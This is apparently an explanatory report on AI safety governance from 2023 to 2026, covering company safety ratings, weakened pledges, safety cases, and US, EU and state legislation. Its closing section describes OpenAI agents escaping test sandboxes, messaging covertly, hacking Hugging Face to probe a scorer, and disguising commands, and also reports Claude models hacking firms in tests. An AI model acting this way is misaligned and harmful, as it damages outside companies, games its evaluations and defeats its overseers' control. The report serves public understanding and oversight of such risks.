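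The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public material and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the American school scale from A+ to F, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

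| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety", which covers companies' plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Such a trial compares what people can do with and without the model's help, and is the most direct way to learn whether the model would help an amateur make a weapon. By OpenAI's own account, outsiders tested its model only after a period of broad use inside the company, which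 was too late to prevent harm from that use.

The institute is hardly neutral. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. One of its graders, David Krueger, proposed the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023. Reviewers who think nobody has a credible plan for controlling superintelligence will give low grades to any company trying to build it, so the ranking is more informative than the absolute grades. The ranking partly agrees with the other two studies. Wang and colleagues put OpenAI first and SaferAI's researchers put Anthropic first, but Anthropic is in the top two in all three assessments.

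### Two promises that weakened

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to solve "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI far more intelligent than people, within four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike would lead it. OpenAI promised the work 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. That amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more computers, but the promise was still large and unusually precise, and OpenAI was committing computing power that every product team wanted.

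Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* magazine, citing people familiar with the team, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent. OpenAI said it disbanded the team to integrate the researchers more closely with its other teams. That summer Sam Altman described the commitment as at least 20 per cent of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. This differed from the original promise, because a company can count many things as safety, including the filters it needs before it can sell a chatbot. Without published figures, outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept either version.

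Anthropic made the other promise in its 2023 policy, where it said it would pause training more capable models whenever it could not meet the safety standards it had set for them. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor, a news site, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. In the new version, it promised to publish plans for its safety work and regular reports on its models' risks.

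Anthropic's argument is serious and closely follows the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. A pledge that the company would have abandoned under pressure was also worth little, and it may be more honest to say so beforehand. But people valued the pledge because it was supposed to hold even when it was hard to keep. Leads are hard to measure and often short, so a company that will pause only when it is comfortably ahead may never pause. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", although the panel still ranked Anthropic's framework first.

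Other companies have made their pledges conditional too. In a clause quoted by AiNews, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind has effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has weakened its own. If every developer may relax its requirements when a rival does, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

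OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models in September 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relates in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that an agent had got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A company with a weaker pledge may therefore still show restraint, though OpenAI paused only after one of its safeguards had failed.

### Safety cases

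Under most company frameworks, a model can pass every required test and still be unsafe, because the tests may be the wrong ones. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues at GovAI proposed addressing this with safety cases, a method from older industries. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of energy, chemicals and transport used to rely mainly on design rules. After serious accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow the rules without thinking hard about whether its system was safe, and safety cases emerged as an alternative.

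A safety case has four parts. The scope is the system covered and the conditions under which the case applies. The objectives define "safe enough", and Buhl and colleagues give the example of a probability below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event killing at least 1,000 people. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports each step. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. Ideally, the developer writes the case before a major decision, and an independent party reviews it before it goes to the decision-maker, such as the board or a regulator.

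For a weak model, the argument can be simple: the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, and cites dangerous-capability evaluations as evidence. Once evaluations no longer support that claim, the developer has to argue that its safeguards would hold or that the model would not use its abilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make either argument reliably for much more capable systems. They also reported criticism that safety cases can create false confidence, and that there was little empirical evidence that they work, even in industries that have used them for decades. They still advised developers to start writing and sharing safety cases, and to commit to using them in future deployment decisions.

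Companies adopted the idea in stages. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes Anthropic's requirement for an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals. The company would have to identify the most immediate risks from such models and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The method was still unsettled. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent" and set out to rethink its foundations.

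OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, said that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for success. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". Buhl and colleagues had used deployment as their main example, so OpenAI went beyond their focus by addressing training.

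Seven weeks later, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. It acknowledged that these requirements slowed its releases. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but both are part of the organisation that wants to release the model.

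The proposal went from a research paper to a reported company practice in about two years, which is fast for advice that delays products. OpenAI dates the tightening of its safeguards to July 2026, when its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, so it probably took the method from the researchers but acted because of the attack. Mowshowitz wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI's September plan would be enough, but that carrying it out in full would be a great improvement.

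### Uptake of the practices that experts endorsed most

In the 2023 survey, 98 per cent of respondents supported each of seven practices: the five with the highest average scores, monitoring systems and their use, and reviewing research internally before publication. By late 2026 companies had adopted them to very different degrees.

| Practice | Furthest degree of uptake | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|
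| Risk assessment before release | Carried out by leading developers | Four of nine companies got an F from the Future of Life Institute |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Carried out, with some outside checks | No human uplift trials on flagship models |
| Red teaming | Carried out by leading developers | Wang and colleagues found that 2 of 16 companies covered every promised risk |
| Safety restrictions on use | Carried out, with uneven results | xAI's Grok made sexual images of real people, reportedly including minors |
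| Monitoring of systems and their use | Carried out, and checked in part at Anthropic | Monitoring inside companies is recent |
| Third-party model audits | Promised, and partly carried out as outside testing | Almost no independent review of developers' own evaluations |
| Internal review before publication | Unclear | Neither of the two broad company ratings covers it |

This is partly because some measures are less burdensome than others. A developer can red-team a finished model in a few weeks, and what it learns also improves the product. Monitoring catches fraud and abuse that would embarrass the company anyway. Monitoring of a company's own use of its models came later, when OpenAI began monitoring everything its Astra model did, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment test before broader use inside the company. An independent audit is more burdensome, for the same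 reasons that make companies wary of embedded evaluators. But some neglected measures would take little money or effort. Half of the 16 companies scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, and of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

Visibility helps explain some of these differences. Journalists, customers and officials can see whether a company has published a framework or a test report more easily than whether its safety team has enough staff or computing power. The shortage in OpenAI's superalignment team became widely known only after its leaders had left. Raters also mostly score what companies publish, so visible practices may look more fully adopted than they are, and good security that is kept secret earns no credit.

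Competition most affects whether companies follow recommendations to hold back. The survey's respondents supported a pause if tests found dangerous capabilities almost as strongly as they supported red teaming. Several companies promised such a pause but later weakened the promise, and Anthropic cited its rivals as the reason. Companies have kept red teaming despite competition because they can do it without falling far behind.

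If competition is the main obstacle, companies should be willing to accept limits that also bind their rivals. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, every such offer depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms, and none of the companies committed to going first. The companies did not say what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it was over, and their offers require nothing of them until a government proposes terms.

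## 2023 to mid-2026: Which recommendations became law

Officials and legislators took up some of the advice from safety researchers, starting with the idea that a company training a very large model should tell the government about it. By mid-2026, however, no government had followed the advice to offer AI companies terms for a joint pause.

### The American executive order

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, mostly instructed federal agencies, but one section bound companies. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Any company that was training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department how it protected the model from theft and what its red-team tests had found. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models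 trained mainly on biological sequences, because such models might help someone design a pathogen. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to declare them.

No publicly known model exceeded the main threshold at the time, so the reporting duty was aimed at the next generation of models. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. Officials could not stop a training run or block a release, even if the test results were alarming.

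A president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress, and the Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal this one, saying it hindered innovation. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months, and the public never learned what the companies had reported.

### The safety institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had given £100 million earlier in 2023. The American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency with no power to regulate AI companies. Paul Christiano, who had helped invent training on human judgements, became the American institute's head of AI safety. Bengio lists him as a senior adviser to the interim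 international report until he took the post. Haas's theory predicts that experts gain influence by taking government posts like this one.

Neither institute could force a company to submit a model. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the American institute in August 2024. Late that year, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

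Britain and the United States then dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would focus on serious crime and national security rather than bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

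After they were renamed, both bodies kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The British institute also kept researching how people might lose control of AI, and had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. CAISI began evaluating Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. Outside testing continued even after a new government ended compulsory reporting, probably because officials of either party could defend it as national security and because companies had agreed to it.

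### SB 1047 and the veto

A California bill went much further in 2024. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it, and its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It concerned "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

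Before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell readily whether the company had followed it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was "unreasonable". The developer would not have needed a licence or other advance approval, but the attorney general could have sued over violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

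The bill also required yearly independent audits from 2026, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and protection for employees who told the authorities about a danger. Companies renting out large amounts of computing power had to identify their customers. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with a seat for an expert in AI safety, would approve updates to the thresholds.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. So did more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle frontier AI safety and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared it would harm universities and open models,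 whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. Anthropic obtained amendments and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions even outside high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

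Acting on one of the first two objections would have extended the bill to more models, while acting on the other would have exempted many uses of the models it already covered. The demand for evidence was more persuasive. In September 2024, no leading developer had said that one of its models might seriously help an amateur make a biological weapon. In May 2025, Anthropic said for the first time that it could not rule this out. In a statement from his office, Wiener answered that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

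### SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Li, who had opposed the bill, was one of the group's three leaders. The group's June 2025 report called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Wiener rewrote his bill accordingly, and Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) said the law built on the experts' recommendations.

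SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. All developers of frontier models must publish a report on each new model before they deploy it. They must also tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the SB 1047 provisions that SB 53 dropped: the shutdown capability, all the duties that applied before training, the yearly audits, the 72-hour deadline and the fines tied to computing cost. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. SB 53 also dropped the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

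Legislators weakened SB 53 further before passing it. One draft required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). The final law has neither requirement. Legislators did add one duty that safety researchers valued, requiring companies to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models.

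Safety advocates were also closely involved in this bill. A California Legislature analysis lists Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, and the Secure AI Project among the bill's three sponsors. Anthropic endorsed it. Other companies spent millions on a late campaign against it, according to Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*.

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so in 2025 Newsom accepted the kind of threshold he had criticised in 2024. His objection to it was probably not decisive. The experts' report may have reassured him, but the new bill also required far less of the companies.

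### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that version prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition, cut the fines by 90%, and made the act much more like SB 53. Two state legislatures had now voted to ban unreasonably dangerous releases, and in both cases the governor kept the ban from becoming law.

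Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework and the country's first mandatory independent audits start in 2028. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

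| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework or protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Removed by amendment | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |
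| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result and must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The version of the bill in Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

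The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements for its framework, including whether it has followed the framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, pointed out that a company could do everything its framework promised and still release something risky. He still called the law "a huge step forward", as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The problem is worse if the framework is as vague as many that SaferAI's researchers rated. SB 1047 addressed this by requiring objective and detailed protocols, whereas the Illinois law only requires a developer to say how it "approaches" each subject. A company may also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

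TechNet, an industry association, made almost the opposite complaint. Its representative told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Both complaints are fair, because an auditor can verify that a company ran the tests it described, but there is no agreed standard yet for judging whether those tests were enough.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but it supported SB 315, as did Anthropic. The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously and the Senate with only five votes against. OpenAI told legislators that it preferred federal rules but that matching laws in California, New York and Illinois could set a national direction. According to Dougherty, legislators estimated that the three states made up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. A company that already has to comply with one such law loses little by accepting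 two similar ones, and may gain if they discourage other states from passing different ones.

One unusual provision requires large developers to register in Illinois. From 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without paying a fee and filing a disclosure statement that gives names, addresses and owners. The requirement resembles a licence, but nobody judges whether the model is safe.

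### The European Union

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament pressed for rules on general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy suggested relying on codes of conduct for these models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. The compromise set light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the largest.

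These duties began on 2 August 2025. Every developer must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data, though developers of openly released models are exempt from some of these duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

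The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, and safety researchers had more direct influence over it than over any of the American laws. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) notes that Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. A researcher from GovAI was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance. The researchers drafted the text but did not have full control over it, because about 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society commented on successive drafts.

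The code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory must report within five days if someone steals a model's weights or the model itself copies them out.

Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

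For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict or recall a model from the European market and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These powers cover placing a model on the market and do not let the Commission stop a company from training one elsewhere.

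### Advice without recommendations

Much of the evidence behind these debates reached officials through the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. An interim version appeared in May 2024, 96 experts produced the first full edition in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated members of its advisory panel. But Bengio and the other writers had full discretion over the content, and the British government had agreed that they should be independent.

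The report describes what AI systems can do, what might go wrong and how well technical safeguards work, but it does not recommend policies. Governments that disagree about regulation can all accept it, as they do the assessments of the UN's climate panel. The drawback is that officials can agree with the report without acting on it.

The report's best-known passage describes a dilemma in which precautions based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted this passage in a bill analysis written after SB 1047 had failed. Legislators were evidently using the report, but the passage presents both sides so evenly that it could have supported a vote either way.

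Dobbe, who studies the safety of software-based systems at Delft University of Technology, thinks the report is based on a misunderstanding of safety. He draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, which developed in response to accidents in fields such as aerospace. In this view, safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, their instructions and the organisation around them, so a model on its own can be neither safe nor unsafe. The report defines safety mainly by whether outputs are harmful, which Dobbe considers a question of reliability.

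Dobbe gives examples to show that a system's safety doesn't depend only on its accuracy. Facial recognition that works perfectly can help a government persecute a minority. A weather model that is sometimes wrong can still be safe in aviation, because pilots receive new measurements and have trained for sudden changes. Dobbe also criticises the report for dwelling on what users intend, arguing that once a malfunction is known to occur, the developer can foresee it and should be responsible for it. He concludes that safe general-purpose AI is "an oxymoron", and that simpler systems would be better in many safety-critical settings.

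The critique is strong when an organisation is deciding whether to use a chatbot in a hospital or a benefits office. It is less convincing for some of the dangers that most concern AGI researchers. A model that can give anyone detailed help with a biological weapon is hazardous in almost every setting, so testing the model is a sensible place to start. Even then, protection depends partly on people, such as the staff who watch for suspicious accounts. Dobbe objected that the European code's working groups had separated technical measures from organisational ones. The finished code and the American laws cover both testing and internal governance, but they do not satisfy his demand that developers design the two together.

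### The case against regulation

Opponents most often argued that rules would slow innovation. Newsom mentioned in his veto that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. SB 1047 exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, so it would not have covered an ordinary start-up. Start-ups worried instead that large developers would stop releasing the models that start-ups built on.

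Open models were harder to regulate because a company cannot recall published weights or control how others alter them. The shutdown rule in the final text of SB 1047 applied only to copies that the developer controlled, although critics said it would make open release impossible. They had a stronger objection to the requirement that developers take reasonable care to prevent modified copies from causing critical harm. This applied unless someone had spent enough on retraining to become the developer of a new model. Meta, which then published the weights of its main models, could hardly have promised to meet it. Safety researchers replied that an irreversible release calls for more caution than a reversible one, but a rule requiring that much caution might well have ended the publication of the most capable models.

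Others thought the evidence was too weak to justify restrictions. That is a strong objection to a ban but only a slight one to disclosure, because companies hold most of the relevant evidence and a disclosure law requires them to share some of it. California's expert group took roughly this position, which may explain how a group led partly by an opponent of SB 1047 could prepare the way for SB 53.

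Rivalry with China became the dominant argument in Washington after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American ones. The following month, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Rivalry is mainly an argument against limits on training that apply to one country alone. If American developers had to slow down and Chinese ones did not, the United States could lose its lead without making anyone safer. The argument is weaker against rules that require companies to publish a framework, which slows them very little, or to guard their models' weights, which makes it harder for a rival power to steal them.

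### Lobbying and election money

Both sides spent money, though in unequal amounts. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund to support candidates who favour light federal rules over state laws. It reported raising $125 million that year. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up separate funds for state elections.

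In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Supporters of regulation had also funded government staff. Politico reported in October 2023 that a network funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for much AI safety research, was covering the salaries of AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Critics saw this as a wealthy donor promoting fears of remote risks. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would burden its smaller competitors. That criticism applies more to a licensing system than to SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall only on companies with revenue above $500 million.

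The better-funded side did not always win. In 2025 industry groups backed a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. SB 53 became law despite the late campaign against it. The effect of lobbying is harder to judge when a governor acted alone, as Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047. He had policy reasons for the veto, but industry and members of his own party had also urged him to issue it.

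### What passed and what did not

By mid-2026, the main recommendations that had become law in the United States and the European Union were that developers disclose how they manage risk and report serious incidents. California and Illinois passed whistleblower protections. Only Illinois required a yearly independent audit, though California later adopted a framework for independent assessments, described in the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

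Two American senators proposed AI licensing in September 2023, a few months after Sam Altman had asked for it, but Congress did not act. For many chatbots, China does require companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering them to the public. Its rules mainly concern political and other forbidden content, so advice about AGI had little influence on them.

Special rules on liability also made little progress. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general seek damages from a developer, while SB 315 explicitly gives private citizens no right to sue. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed directive on AI liability, saying there was no prospect of agreement. Europe has updated its general law on defective products to include software, but the law does not specifically address catastrophic risks.

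No American or European law limits how capable a model a company may train. The nearest attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to meet certain conditions before training a model but would not have capped its capability.

Most of the measures that passed were ones that leading developers had already adopted, such as publishing a safety framework, so those companies had to change little. The laws still matter because they also apply to companies that had made no voluntary commitments, and they make it an offence to mislead the public about the risks. But they let developers decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas a licence requirement or a limit on training would have taken that decision away from them.

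Companies had strong commercial reasons to keep that decision. Legislators also lacked a test that could replace the developer's judgement. An official can check whether a report arrived within 72 hours, and an auditor can check whether a company ran the evaluations it listed, but nobody has a reliable method for certifying that a frontier model is safe. A licensing authority would therefore have had to rely on judgements that experts dispute. Critch wanted technical researchers to develop such methods before legislators asked for them, but they had not done so for licensing.

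## July to November 2026: AI agents attack real systems and companies respond

Until the summer of 2026, people who feared that AI would escape its developers' control argued mostly from theory and staged tests. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own for hours or days) broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers.

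### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and use security flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that OpenAI designed to keep it away from the internet and from other agents. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

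Starting on 8 July, agents that were stuck found ways to leave each other messages on a shared service inside OpenAI and then to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of its servers, collected credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of this activity. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

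OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

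Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, though a few refused. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, always in small trials, agents disguised some of their commands.

The critics of 2023 had complained that nobody could point to an AI doing serious harm that no person had asked for. This was such a case, because OpenAI had set the agents a hacking exercise but nobody had told them to hack a real company. However, the agents were trying to get a better test score, which is far from the scenarios in which AI ends human life. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, agreed on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and added that it "might be the last one we get".

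### Missed signals and a limited investigation

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service they were using. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, a day before the agents broke out again. The leaders who handled the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

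OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test because filters that block dangerous behaviour would have hidden what the model could do. But monitoring software can read an agent's reasoning without lowering its score. Nearly every expert surveyed in 2023 had recommended monitoring, and OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents in this way, but not these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

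Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, suggested that missing safeguards inside companies had contributed to several of the year's incidents. He told reporters that the tests companies publish before releasing a model may not reflect how they had been using it, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026).

OpenAI set narrow terms for the outside investigation. It first offered the investigators two days on its premises, later extended to six. It chose the period and the questions they could examine, excluded its safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned remedies, and could redact anything confidential. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and warned that the agents were often unreliable. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admitted that, while editing, they had considered that a harsh report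 might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. They stood by their conclusions and said OpenAI had redacted nothing important beyond what the report noted.

According to The Decoder, METR then recommended that independent investigators look for the root causes of such incidents, with deep access and weeks or months for the work. The investigators would examine whether a model had learned to misbehave in particular training runs, and whether the developer's fixes would be effective.

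Other companies soon reported incidents too. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests that also lacked the monitoring it uses on its public versions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a "wave of admissions", including one about an Australian government website. It also links to a report that misconfigurations by one outside testing firm, Irregular, had led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's own review kept growing, and by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

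### The staff letter and the August pauses

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) noted that the signatories asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

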